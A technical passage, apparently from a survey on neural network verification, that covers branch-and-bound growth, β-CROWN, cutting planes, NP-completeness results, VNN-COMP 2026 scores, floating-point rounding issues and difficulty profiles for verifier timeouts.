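The constructed network shows where the growth comes from. Take $P = 100$, and suppose the verifier uses the triangle relaxation and recomputes every neuron's range after each split. Before any splits, its lower bound on each ReLU pair's contribution is $-\tfrac13$, so its lower bound on the sum over all 100 pairs is $-33\tfrac13$. To prove $y > 0$, it must show that the sum is above $-25$, so the splits leading to each leaf must raise the bound by more than $8\tfrac13$. All the gains below are multiples of $\tfrac13$, so the total gain must be at least $\tfrac{26}{3}$.

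Suppose first that the verifier splits on the neurons $\max(0, s_i)$.

- If $s_i \ge 0$, both ReLUs in the pair become linear and their difference is exactly 1. The pair's bound rises from $-\tfrac13$ to 1, a gain of four thirds.
- If $s_i \le 0$, the second ReLU outputs 0 and the first can't be negative. The pair's bound rises to 0, a gain of one third.

Let $N(n)$ be the number of leaves needed when $n$ thirds are still missing. Each split produces one case with $n - 1$ missing and one with $n - 4$, so

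$$N(n) = N(n-1) + N(n-4), \qquad N(n) = 1 \text{ for } n \le 0.$$

The values start 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 10 and reach $N(26) = 6{,}272$. Leaves range from seven to 26 splits deep.

The verifier could instead split on the neurons $\max(0, s_i + 1)$. If $s_i \le -1$, both ReLUs output 0. If $s_i \ge -1$, the recomputed triangle for the second ReLU gives a lower bound of 0 on the difference. Each case gains only one third, so every leaf is 26 splits deep and there are $2^{26}$ leaves, about 67 million. Halving the range of each input at $s_i = -\tfrac12$ gives a number of leaves between these two extremes, because one case gains one third and the other gains five sixths.

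| What the verifier splits on | Leaves at $P = 20$ | Leaves at $P = 100$ | Leaves at $P = 400$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\max(0, s_i)$ | 10 | 6,272 | about $2 \times 10^{14}$ |
| the input $s_i$, at its midpoint | 14 | about 70,000 | about $5 \times 10^{18}$ |
| $\max(0, s_i + 1)$ | 64 | about 67 million | about $3 \times 10^{30}$ |

A better choice of neuron cuts the number of leaves by a factor of more than 10,000 at $P = 100$, but the growth is still exponential, and the count doubles with roughly every nine extra inputs. This is because each split improves the bound for only one pair, and about a quarter of the pairs need a split in the worst case.

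Finding the better neuron to split doesn't require understanding the network, because a program can try both and compare the bounds. Scoring each neuron only by the worse of its two cases would produce a tie, since both gain one third there, so the program must also count the better case to choose $\max(0, s_i)$.

### β-CROWN: making each split count

A linear program includes the constraints from splits directly. CROWN is faster but uses only part of the information from a split. It makes the chosen ReLU linear, then takes the minimum over the whole input box, including inputs the split has excluded.

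In the constructed network, the first ReLU outputs 0 when $s_i \le -1$. If we split on this case but leave the second ReLU's range unchanged, CROWN's bound on the difference is $-\tfrac13(s_i + 2)$. Its minimum over $[-2, 1]$ is $-1$, at $s_i = 1$, which is outside this case. That minimum is worse than the $-\tfrac13$ that α-CROWN had before the split.

β-CROWN, which Wang and colleagues introduced, corrects this with one multiplier $\beta \ge 0$ for each split. If the split requires $z \le 0$, the method adds $\beta z$ to the lower bound, and if it requires $z \ge 0$, it subtracts $\beta z$. For inputs that satisfy the split, the extra term is zero or negative, so the bound stays valid whatever the value of $\beta$. For excluded inputs, the term is positive and raises the bound. In the example, the bound becomes

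$$-\tfrac13(s_i + 2) + \beta(s_i + 1).$$

With $\beta = \tfrac13$ the terms in $s_i$ cancel and leave $-\tfrac13$. The verifier uses gradient ascent to find good multipliers and slopes $\alpha$ together. To get from $-\tfrac13$ to the 0 assumed in the leaf counts, it must also use the split to recompute the second ReLU's range. β-CROWN recomputes ranges, but the formula Wang and colleagues give for a neuron's range uses only splits in earlier layers. Both ReLUs of a pair are in the same layer, so by that formula, splitting on $\max(0, s_i + 1)$ would not narrow the second ReLU's range.

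The multipliers can also be used to detect contradictory splits. For example, no input satisfies both $s_i \ge 0$ and $s_i + 1 \le 0$. With the same $\beta$ for both splits, the extra terms are $-\beta s_i + \beta(s_i + 1) = \beta$, so increasing $\beta$ raises the bound without limit, which shows that the case is empty. CROWN can't detect this, so branch and bound with CROWN alone is not complete, as Wang and colleagues point out. Using β-CROWN makes it complete. They also prove that if the neurons' ranges are held fixed, the best slopes and multipliers give the same bound as a linear program.

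The main gain is speed, because a graphics processor can bound many cases at once. In the β-CROWN paper's largest comparison, a 2020-era verifier that used linear programs with BaBSR averaged about 1,000 branches and 2,368 seconds per query. β-CROWN with the same branching rule averaged about 510,000 branches in 226 seconds, and it left fewer queries unanswered after an hour. The two ran on different hardware, so the algorithm doesn't account for all of the difference.

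Splitting also did better than relaxing several neurons together. On a digit classifier with five layers of 100 ReLUs, CROWN proved robustness for 16.0% of test images, and PRIMA, a strong multi-neuron method, for 51.0%. β-CROWN with branch and bound reached 69.9% in less time than PRIMA. β-CROWN spent part of its time computing tight ranges for some neurons with a mixed-integer solver.

Faster verification only partly offsets exponential growth. With filtered smart branching, β-CROWN averaged about 1,760 branches per second on that largest comparison. If it handled the constructed network at the same rate, the 6,272 leaves would take under four seconds, the 67 million about 11 hours, and the $2 \times 10^{14}$ leaves at $P = 400$ about 3,500 years.

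### Cutting planes

A cut is an extra constraint, such as $h_1 \ge h_2$, that is true of the network and removes behaviours from the relaxation that the network cannot produce. Adding this cut for one pair improves the bound by $1/3$ without any split. Cuts for 26 pairs are enough to prove the property at the root of the tree when $P = 100$, and 101 pairs are enough when $P = 400$. The number of cuts needed grows linearly with $P$, while the number of leaves grows exponentially.

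α,β-CROWN includes two cutting-plane methods, as its developers explain in the competition report by Ladner and colleagues. GCP-CROWN (2022) allows bound propagation to use general cuts. BICCOS (2024) infers cuts from the branch-and-bound search itself.

Ruling out a combination of splits is one way to get a cut. Write $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ for the binary variables of the two ReLUs in a pair. The second can't be active (above zero) while the first is inactive, so $\delta_2 = 1$ and $\delta_1 = 0$ can't occur together. As a linear constraint, this is

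$$\delta_2 \le \delta_1.$$

This cut is true, but it doesn't improve the bound because the relaxation allows fractions. At $s_i = -1$, both variables can equal $\tfrac13$, which still allows the false value $h_2 = \tfrac13$. The cut $h_1 \ge h_2$ comes from the same fact about the network, yet it closes the gap completely. A method that generates cuts automatically therefore has to find a true cut in a form that improves the bound.

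### Learning from conflicts

If a case with certain splits contains no counterexample, a verifier can also record a conflict clause, a logical constraint that those splits can't all hold in any counterexample. Later, if all but one of the splits in a clause are in force, the remaining neuron must be on the other side of zero in any counterexample, so the verifier doesn't need to split on it. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the 2026 competition, builds its search around learning these clauses.

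Verifiers normally discard these clauses at the end of each query. But many applications require a long series of related queries, for example to find the largest distance within which a classifier is robust. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) reuses the clauses when the new query has the same network, an input set contained in the old one, and a set of forbidden outputs contained in the old one. If a combination of splits contained no counterexample before, it can't contain one in the narrower query. Clauses learned at a distance of 0.1 are therefore valid at 0.05, but not the other way round.

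After the usual bounding in each case, a SAT solver checks the current splits against the stored clauses. It either closes the case or determines which side of zero some further neurons must be on. Elsaleh and colleagues added this to the Marabou verifier and tested it on finding the largest robust distance, splitting the input set repeatedly, and finding the smallest set of input features that guarantees a prediction. The speedup was at most 1.9 times. This is useful because the method works with any branch-and-bound verifier, but a constant factor does little to offset exponential growth. On the constructed network with the better choice of neuron, running 1.9 times faster would allow about eight more inputs in the same time.

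### Why verification is NP-complete

Probably no algorithm can avoid exponential growth on every network, because verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It is NP-complete if, in addition, a computer can quickly translate every other problem in NP into it. A fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore give fast algorithms for all of them. Nobody has found one, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

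Here the solution to be checked is a counterexample, and checking it means running the network once. This argument works only if, whenever counterexamples exist, at least one is short enough to write down. The original proof by Katz and colleagues didn't establish this. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) filled the gap by using a choice of which side of zero each ReLU is on, instead of an input, as the solution to be checked. Fixing those choices leaves a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly.

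To show that verification is as hard as anything in NP, Katz and colleagues translated 3-SAT into it. A 3-SAT problem asks whether some choice of true and false makes every clause of a formula true, where each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or". Represent true by 1 and false by 0, and give the network one input for each variable. A negated variable is $1 - x$. For the clause "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$", the network computes

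$$1 - \max\big(0,\; 1 - (a + b + 1 - c)\big) = 1 - \max(0,\; c - a - b).$$

This is 0 if $c = 1$ and $a = b = 0$, the only combination that makes the clause false. Otherwise it is 1. The ReLU keeps the value at 1 even when two or three parts of the clause are true. The network adds the values for all $n$ clauses, and the sum is $n$ only if every clause is true.

Real inputs can also lie between 0 and 1, so the query has to exclude those values. As printed, the expression that Katz and colleagues use for this doesn't work, because it outputs an allowed value at every point between 0 and 1. The following one does:

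$$\max(0, x) - \max(0, 2x - 1).$$

It equals $x$ up to $\tfrac12$ and $1 - x$ after that, so on $[0, 1]$ it is zero only at 0 and 1. The sum of these expressions over all the inputs is the network's second output. The query is then whether some input makes the first output at least $n$ and the second at most 0. The answer is sat exactly when the formula can be made true, so a fast verifier for all such networks would also solve 3-SAT fast.

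### Narrow networks, shallow networks and transformers

Activation functions make verification hard. If every neuron simply passes on its weighted sum, the query reduces to a linear program, as *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) notes. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that with ReLU activations, one hidden layer and a single output are enough to make the problem hard. The constructed network has the same shape. The paper's result is that proving no counterexample exists (the unsat side of the problem) is coNP-hard.

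For networks with one hidden layer, verification time depends heavily on the number of inputs. Ferlez and Shoukry (2020), in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, prove that it grows only polynomially with the number of neurons if everything else stays fixed. Each neuron switches along a flat boundary in the input space, and $n$ such boundaries divide a space of $d$ dimensions into at most roughly $n^d$ regions. A verifier can check every region if $d$ is 2, but not if it is 100.

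Verification can be hard even for a deep network with a single input. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that the problem is NP-complete for networks with one input in $[0, 1]$ and four neurons per layer. Its construction uses depth to reduce the interval to $2^n$ separate points, each of which can encode a different assignment of true and false. With one neuron per layer, the problem is easy, because the function can only rise or only fall and has few linear pieces. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) also proves NP-completeness at width four, when the input and output sets are convex.

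Other kinds of network can be even harder to verify. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) lists earlier results showing that, for networks with low-precision arithmetic, verifying some properties is PSPACE-hard (at least as hard as NP-complete problems, and probably harder). It also lists results showing that verification is undecidable for some networks on graphs, meaning that no algorithm can answer every query correctly, however long it runs.

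For transformers, the difficulty depends on the length of the input. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, study encoders that read a sequence of symbols and output one number. They ask whether any sequence makes the encoder output 1. If the sequence can have any length, the problem is undecidable for a class of encoders common in theoretical work, in which attention selects only the highest-scoring positions. It remains undecidable even if the precision is limited to a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the length.

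Limiting the sequence length makes the problem decidable. The problem is then NP-complete if input size includes the maximum length itself, and NEXPTIME-complete if it includes only the number of digits in that length. Some problems in NEXPTIME provably take more than polynomial time. Fixed-precision arithmetic, which real computers use, also makes the problem decidable for sequences of any length, but the problem can still be NEXPTIME-hard.

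These results rule out a verifier that is automatic, sound and complete for all encoders in the undecidable class. They don't rule out incomplete verifiers, and Sälzer and colleagues note that the existing transformer verifiers they cite are incomplete. The results also don't apply directly to local robustness, which usually involves a fixed number of tokens and small changes to their vectors.

### What hardness does not say about a given network

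NP-completeness applies to a whole family of queries. If P ≠ NP, as is commonly believed, every algorithm that solves the whole family takes more than polynomial time on some queries as they get larger. We can't infer from this how long a particular query will take, especially since trained networks aren't built from logical formulas like the networks in the hardness proof.

Even networks built this way can be easy to verify. The competition's SAT ReLU benchmark turns 100 random 3-SAT formulas into networks with one hidden layer. The formulas have up to 100 variables and up to five clauses per variable. Half of the formulas can be made true, and the answers are known in advance. Ladner and colleagues report that four of the 13 tools, including α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, answered all 100 correctly, with an average time limit of about 100 seconds.

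How hard a property is to verify also depends on how the network implements its function. Another benchmark in the competition, ReluSplitter, rewrites the network in an existing query so that it has more unstable neurons but computes exactly the same function, which makes the same property harder to prove.

The constructed network has an exponential number of leaves because the verifier splits one neuron at a time and bounds each case with triangles. This number doesn't depend on NP-completeness, and would be the same even if someone found a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. With $P = 400$, such a verifier would time out under any realistic limit, although 101 extra constraints are enough for a proof. A timeout alone therefore doesn't show whether the query is hard for every method or only for the one used.

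## The different ways a verifier fails

People call several different outcomes a verification failure. A verifier can time out, return "unknown", reject a network that contains an operation it doesn't support, or give a wrong answer. It can also give a correct answer about a property that isn't the one people wanted to verify.

| Outcome | What it establishes about the property | What might help |
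|---|---|---|
| Timeout or memory exhaustion | at most a lower bound on the margin | more time or memory, a better method, a network that is easier to verify |
| "Unknown" from an incomplete method | at most a lower bound on the margin | a tighter or complete method |
| Unsupported operation | nothing | extending the verifier or rewriting the network |
| Wrong answer | nothing, although it looks like a result | correcting the verifier or accounting for rounding |
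| Correct answer about an unwanted property | something true but of little use | restating the property |

A verifier that finds a counterexample has worked correctly. When Reluplex found an input that violated property 8 of ACAS Xu, the fault was in the network, not the verifier.

### What the competition scores measure

The regular track of the 2026 competition had 24 benchmarks, and the best tool on each benchmark received 100 points. The other tools received points in proportion, so the highest possible total was 2,400. Ladner and colleagues report these results for seven of the 13 tools:

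| Tool | Score | Correct answers (of 3,373) | Wrong answers or invalid counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 955 |

Vibecheck was a new entrant, which its developers built with an AI coding assistant.

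A tool can score highly and still leave many queries unanswered. α,β-CROWN received 100 points on 21 of the 24 benchmarks, but on one of them it answered only 38 of 60 queries, which was still more than any other tool. In total, it failed to answer 209 queries correctly, 190 of them from five benchmarks of image classifiers, including 77 from small vision transformers. It answered one of the 209 incorrectly. The other 208 were timeouts, crashes or "unknown" results, which all score zero, and the published totals don't separate them.

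The totals are also hard to compare across years. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 1566.9 points for α,β-CROWN, but that year had only 16 regular benchmarks and seven tools. ACAS Xu allows a fairer comparison because both competitions used the same 186 queries and time limit. α,β-CROWN answered all of them both times, and NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, improved from 110 to 177. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, α,β-CROWN improved from 129 to 160 correct answers out of 200, but the images in that benchmark are chosen at random, so some of the improvement may be due to easier queries.

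### Timeouts on networks trained for verification

Certified training makes networks easier to verify, but many queries about them still time out. The proposer of the competition's Challenging Certified Training benchmark trained six image classifiers this way, all convolutional networks, in which each neuron takes input from only a small patch of the previous layer. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 timed out, using about 35 days of computing time.

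Three of the networks are wider versions of the other three. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a radius of 2/255 lets each value change by up to 2.

| Images and radius | Network | Accuracy | Proved robust | Timeouts | Possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
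| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% |

The last column follows from the two before it. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly throughout the allowed box. It is at least the share that the verifier proved, and at most that share plus the share that timed out.

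On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, the wide network had more than twice as many timeouts as the standard one. The share of images that α,β-CROWN proved robust was almost six percentage points lower for the wide network, but the share that timed out was higher by more than that, so the wide network could be either more or less robust. The ranges of possible robustness overlap in all three pairs, so the results don't show which network in any pair is more robust.

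At radius 8/255, the wide network had about as many timeouts as the standard one (132 and 134), so more neurons don't always make a network harder to verify. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width, though, because the two networks were trained separately and have different weights.

For the competition, the proposer chose ten queries per network, including three that had timed out. The time limit averaged six minutes per query. α,β-CROWN answered 38 of the 60 queries, Vibecheck 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16.

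A verifier can also run out of memory. CROWN's bound on a neuron is a linear function with one coefficient per input. The competition's largest network, the image classifier VGGNet-16, has 150,528 inputs. At four bytes per coefficient, lower bounds for 100,000 neurons take about 60 gigabytes, but the graphics processor that most of the tools used has 24. A verifier can save memory by bounding fewer neurons at a time, but this takes longer and can cause a timeout. Only four tools answered any of the VGGNet-16 queries.

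### Unknown results and unsupported operations

An incomplete method often stops well before the time limit. On the constructed network, the triangle relaxation gives a lower bound of $-\tfrac1{12}$ almost immediately. More time would not change that bound, but it might let a branch-and-bound verifier that timed out finish. Recording both results only as "not verified" leaves out whether more time might help.

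A verifier may also be unable to process a query because it doesn't support the network's layers or operations. Bright, another competition entrant, supports only ReLU networks with fully connected or convolutional layers, and it entered 11 benchmarks. Agate doesn't support operations whose output size depends on the input. On the traffic-sign benchmark, whose networks restrict many weights and activations to $-1$ or $1$, only three of the 13 tools answered any queries correctly.

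The property can also be hard to express. One benchmark tests whether a network's predictions for a power grid stay within the grid's physical limits, and checking this involves sines and cosines. The competition's original file format can't express these functions, so the benchmark's proposers built the calculation into the network. A new version, introduced in 2026, allows nonlinear properties and properties that involve several networks.

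People also work around unsupported operations by changing the network. One benchmark is based on a database index in which a first network chooses which of several others to run. Verifiers don't handle that choice well, so the benchmark's proposers trained one larger network to replace the whole system. The vision transformers in the competition have only two or three layers, and they use batch normalization, which is easier to verify, instead of the standard layer normalization. A proof about the replacement network doesn't apply to the original.

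### Wrong answers

A wrong answer is more dangerous than a missing one because it looks like any other answer. The competition therefore deducts 150 points for each wrong answer, and in 2026 this penalty changed the ranking. On safeNLP, a benchmark of small networks that classify sentences, NeuralSAT earned 9,630 points for 963 correct answers but lost 12,900 for 86 wrong ones, which reduced its score for that benchmark to zero. Eight wrong answers also reduced its SoundnessBench score to zero. If all 94 wrong answers had been timeouts, NeuralSAT would have scored about 1,866 in total and finished third, ahead of PyRAT.

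The count of wrong answers includes both false proofs and sat answers with a missing or invalid counterexample. In the second case, the property may really be false. Agate's developer reports that a last-minute bug made the tool's counterexamples invalid, which probably explains most of its 955 penalties. On safeNLP, Agate received 661 penalties, and α,β-CROWN found 662 of the properties false.

The cause of NeuralSAT's errors is less clear. In 2025 it answered 1,070 of 1,080 safeNLP queries correctly and none wrongly. Both competition reports list the same version of its code. If that is accurate, something other than the code must explain the difference, such as the selection of queries, the new file format or the stricter check on counterexamples.

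Some wrong answers may also have gone unnoticed. A verifier loses points for a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. ACT, which came tenth overall, answered unsat on all 200 queries about vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT received 100 points and α,β-CROWN 61.5, its largest loss on any benchmark. ACT's answers may all be correct. But the proposers had removed most of the queries that an attack could falsify, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore not reveal unsound verifiers.

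### Rounding and the decision boundary

Some contradictions between verifiers come from rounding. Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits, and round after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In the common 32-bit format, $(10^8 - 10^8) + 1$ gives 1, but $(10^8 + 1) - 10^8$ gives 0 because $10^8 + 1$ rounds to $10^8$.

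Rounding can make a property that is true of a network's formula false for the program that computes it. In the constructed network, the bracket $\max(0, s_i + 1) - \max(0, s_i)$ is exactly 1 whenever $s_i \ge 0$. But in 32-bit arithmetic, if $s_i = 2^{-24}$, the sum $s_i + 1$ rounds to 1, and the bracket is $1 - 2^{-24}$. A proof from the formula that the bracket never falls below 1 for these inputs would therefore not hold for the program. In BFloat16, a 16-bit format that some AI hardware uses, the same thing happens at $s_i = 2^{-8}$, and the result is about 0.996. The property $y > 0$ still holds in 32-bit arithmetic because the constant $\tfrac14$ is much larger than the errors.

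Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give an example with SoftSign, an activation function that computes $x/(|x| + 1)$. In exact arithmetic its output never decreases as $x$ grows, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at $x = 15$ to 0.93749994 at about $x = 15.000003$.

Rounding can make a verifier's result wrong in two ways. First, rounding in the verifier's own calculations can push a lower bound slightly above the true minimum. The verifier can avoid this by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. PyRAT's developers say their tool is sound under floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor. Second, the deployed network also rounds, so even perfect bounds on the network's mathematical formula may not hold for the program that computes it. The program's output can depend on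 the hardware and on the order of its additions.

Someone could deliberately exploit rounding differences. A network that computes $(x + 10^8) - 10^8$ at $x = 1$ gets 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. Later layers can multiply that difference by a large weight and change the prediction. *No Soundness in the Real World* includes networks like this, which show why a proof needs to state which arithmetic it covers. Ordinary networks can be affected too. According to Manino and colleagues, earlier work found rounding differences large enough to invalidate many proofs from neural network verifiers.

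Rounding matters most at the decision boundary, where a tiny change in the output makes a true property false. In 2025, the competition's organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. They published two sets of results, one with no tolerance and one that accepted counterexamples that missed the required output by at most $10^{-6}$.

Without this small tolerance, NNV came first on CIFAR-100 with 190 proofs on 200 queries. α,β-CROWN received credit for 29 counterexamples on the same queries, so both tools earned points for contradictory answers on at least 19 of them. With the tolerance, 19 of NNV's proofs counted as wrong and its score fell from 100 to 0. NNV may have produced so many proofs because it includes a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. Over the whole regular track, the tolerance raised the number of wrong answers from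 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT, from 2 to 20 for CORA, and from 55 to 437 for SobolBox.

A tolerance can also penalize a correct proof. Suppose the constant in the constructed network were 0.0000005 instead of $\tfrac14$. The property $y > 0$ would still hold, since the smallest output would be 0.0000005. But with a tolerance of $10^{-6}$, an input where every $s_i$ is $-2$ would count as a counterexample, and a tool that proved the property would lose 150 points.

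The organisers changed the rule in 2026. The input of a counterexample must now lie exactly within the allowed set. The organisers run the network on it with fixed versions of the software, and there are three possible results:

- If the output violates the property exactly, the sat answer is correct, and any tool that answered unsat is wrong.
- If the output misses a violation by at most $10^{-4}$, the sat answer earns full points but doesn't count against tools that answered unsat.
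- Otherwise the sat answer is wrong.

In the example, the correct proof would now keep its points, but the false counterexample would also earn 10 points. Ladner and colleagues describe the rule as a compromise. The organisers' run of the network also involves rounding, so a result very close to the boundary may still depend on the software they use.

### Benchmarks with known answers

If every verifier makes the same mistake on a query, comparing their answers won't reveal it. Some benchmarks avoid this problem because their proposers know the answers in advance.

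SoundnessBench is a benchmark with planted counterexamples. In 2026, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 45 of its 60 queries, Vibecheck for 39 and PyRAT for 7. SuperSimple's gradient attack found none, although it found 85% as many as α,β-CROWN over the whole regular track. α,β-CROWN also gave its only wrong answer of the regular track on this benchmark. It answered the other 59 queries correctly, but the penalty for the wrong answer put it behind Vibecheck, which answered 53 correctly and none wrongly.

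So far, the competition has not used these known answers for scoring. In 2025, α,β-CROWN answered sat on all 50 SoundnessBench queries. With no tolerance, NeuralSAT received points for 12 unsat answers to these queries and CORA for 18. Under the small tolerance, the two tools' wrong answers increased by the same numbers, which suggests that the rule for checking counterexamples alone determined whether these answers earned points or a penalty. The organisers say they will explore using known answers in future. In the longer term, they want tools to produce proofs of their unsat answers that others can check.

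SAT ReLU, the benchmark built from 3-SAT formulas, requires high numerical precision because every input of a counterexample must be exactly 0 or 1. With the expression given earlier, an input of 0.999 puts the second output 0.001 above its limit, which is ten times the tolerance. All 14 of SuperSimple's penalties came from this benchmark. A gradient attack that stops just short of a valid input would produce such invalid counterexamples, but the published results don't confirm that this happened.

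### Verifying the program

One way to account for rounding is to verify the program that runs the network. Software verifiers already check other kinds of code, and many model floating-point arithmetic exactly. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 C programs ranging from single mathematical functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. The researchers know the correct answer for each program, either from how they constructed it or from checking every possible input, which is feasible for a function of one 32-bit number because there are only about 4.3 billion inputs.

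On average, the tools gave a correct answer on 11% of the programs, a wrong one on 3%, and no answer on the rest, so about one in five of their answers was wrong. They couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time. Some of the programs call standard library functions such as tanh, whose exact behaviour varies between systems. Manino and colleagues gave the tools explicit code for these functions, but this improved the results only slightly.

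Current verifiers that can handle large networks mostly treat them as formulas over the real numbers, while those that model the program's arithmetic work only on small pieces of code. A developer who needs a guarantee about a deployed network can partly compensate by requiring a larger margin. A proof that the margin stays above 0.01 is still useful if rounding changes the margin by at most 0.001, but someone has to establish that limit for the hardware the network runs on.

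### Correct answers to the wrong question

Even a perfect verifier checks only the property it is given, which can differ from what people want to know. safeNLP is an example. It takes sentences, such as questions asking a chatbot whether it is human, and generates rewordings with the same meaning. It converts each version into a list of 30 numbers and draws the smallest box containing all the versions of a sentence. The verifier then checks whether the network puts every point in the box in the same class.

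Most points in such a box don't correspond to any sentence, so the counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found for 662 of the 1,080 properties don't show that the network misclassifies any actual sentence. A proof covers all the rewordings that the proposers generated, but a user may phrase the question in a way that falls outside the box.

MetaRoom, a benchmark for indoor robots, has a similar mismatch. It is meant to test whether a classifier gives the same answer when the camera moves or turns slightly. Such a movement has one degree of freedom, but in the query each of 5,376 pixel values can vary independently over the range it covers during the movement. The resulting set includes the images from every allowed camera position, so a proof for the whole set also holds for the movement, but a counterexample may be an image that no camera position could produce.

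The property can also be too strict about the output, as property 2 of ACAS Xu was. In all these cases, a faster verifier would only give the same answer sooner. To find out whether a safeNLP counterexample matters, someone would have to look for a real sentence that the network misclassifies in the same way.

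## Diagnosing a timeout from measurements

Diagnosing a timeout means identifying a cause whose removal would let the run finish. Someone could correctly predict every timeout without identifying anything they could change to prevent it.

The constructed network shows the difference between predicting a timeout and diagnosing it. With $P = 400$, branch and bound with triangles needs about $2 \times 10^{14}$ leaves even with the better choice of neurons, so a timeout is easy to predict. A diagnosis would be that the relaxation lacks the constraint $h_1 \ge h_2$, because adding it for 101 pairs proves the property without splits. A timeout can have more than one cause in this sense. With $P = 100$ and splits on the neurons $\max(0, s_i + 1)$, the verifier needs 67 million leaves, and either the extra constraints or a better choice of neuron would let it finish in seconds.

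The direct way to test a diagnosis is to remove the suspected cause and rerun the verifier with everything else, including the time limit, unchanged. Researchers more often measure many queries and look for a feature that the timeouts share. That feature may be a cause, or it may only accompany one.

### Queries with known answers

On an ordinary benchmark, a timeout leaves open whether the property is true. The verifier may have missed a proof or a well-hidden counterexample, and these problems need different fixes. VeriStress-GT, a framework by Troxell and colleagues, avoids this uncertainty by generating each network together with an argument that it is robust. It has nine constructions, each with settings that make the query harder without changing the answer.

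One of them, the paired-bias network, is a convolutional version of the constructed network. Another, called MEAP (for mutually exclusive activation patterns), also pairs its ReLUs, but the two inputs in a pair move in opposite directions:

$$z_1 = \gamma + t, \qquad z_2 = \gamma - t,$$

where $t$ is a weighted sum of the changes to the input and $\gamma$ is a positive constant. The two always add up to $2\gamma$, so the larger is at least $\gamma$. The network takes the larger output of each pair, then the smallest of these over all pairs, and uses the result as the correct class's score. Every other class scores 0, so the margin is at least $\gamma$. If the allowed inputs let $t$ go beyond $\gamma$ in both directions, all these ReLUs are unstable.

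Two constructions place the query close to a counterexample. The first, for the exact-radius networks, uses a mixed-integer solver to find the smallest change to the input that makes another class tie with the correct one. The query uses a fixed fraction of that distance, from 0.5 up to 0.99999. The second uses polynomial networks, which raise each hidden neuron's value to a power instead of applying a ReLU. Troxell and colleagues find a point on the decision boundary of such a network, move a short way from it, and draw a box that stops just before the boundary point.

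The other five use different arguments:

- In the input-corner networks, the margin is a concave function, so its minimum over a box lies at a corner, and checking the corners is enough.
- The constant-on-box networks begin with ReLUs that output the same values for every allowed input, so whatever follows them is constant too.
- Each layer of the contractive networks shrinks any change to the input by a fixed factor.
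- The last two are attention networks. In one, the order of the attention scores can't change. In the other, one token receives most of the attention weight, so the output stays close to that token's value.

The guarantees for the labels differ in strength. The exact-radius labels depend on a solver with numerical tolerances, which matter when the query uses 99.999% of the computed distance. For the polynomial networks, the researchers check that the boundary stays outside the box by running a local optimiser from 50 random starting points. This search can miss a crossing, so it doesn't prove those labels.

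The test suite has 225 queries, all labelled robust. Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on them with a limit of 600 seconds per query, or 360 seconds for the polynomial networks. Marabou, NeuralSAT and nnenum returned eight false counterexamples (sat answers) in total. The researchers attribute many of these to numerical tolerances, and a separate set of non-robust queries exposed a bug in one verifier. But most failures were timeouts or unsupported operations.

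### The Difficulty Profile

Troxell and colleagues compute five numbers for each query, which they call its Difficulty Profile, to find out why some queries time out. They designed the profile to need no access to a verifier's internals. They compute most of the numbers from a set $S$ of sampled inputs, some spread uniformly over the box and others concentrated near its boundary.

The first is the lowest margin in the sample:

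$$\widehat{M}_{\min} = \min_{x \in S} \mu(x).$$

A small value suggests that a counterexample is near, so the verifier needs accurate bounds.

The second, the interval gap, compares that margin with the lower bound $L_{\text{IBP}}$ from interval bound propagation:

$$G_{\text{IBP}} = \frac{\widehat{M}_{\min} - L_{\text{IBP}}}{|\widehat{M}_{\min}| + \eta},$$

where $\eta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A large value means that interval bounds lose a lot compared with the margin to be proved.

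The third is the unstable fraction $U$, the share of ReLUs that are unstable under interval bounds. For smooth activation functions, $U$ is the share of neurons whose slope varies by more than a threshold.

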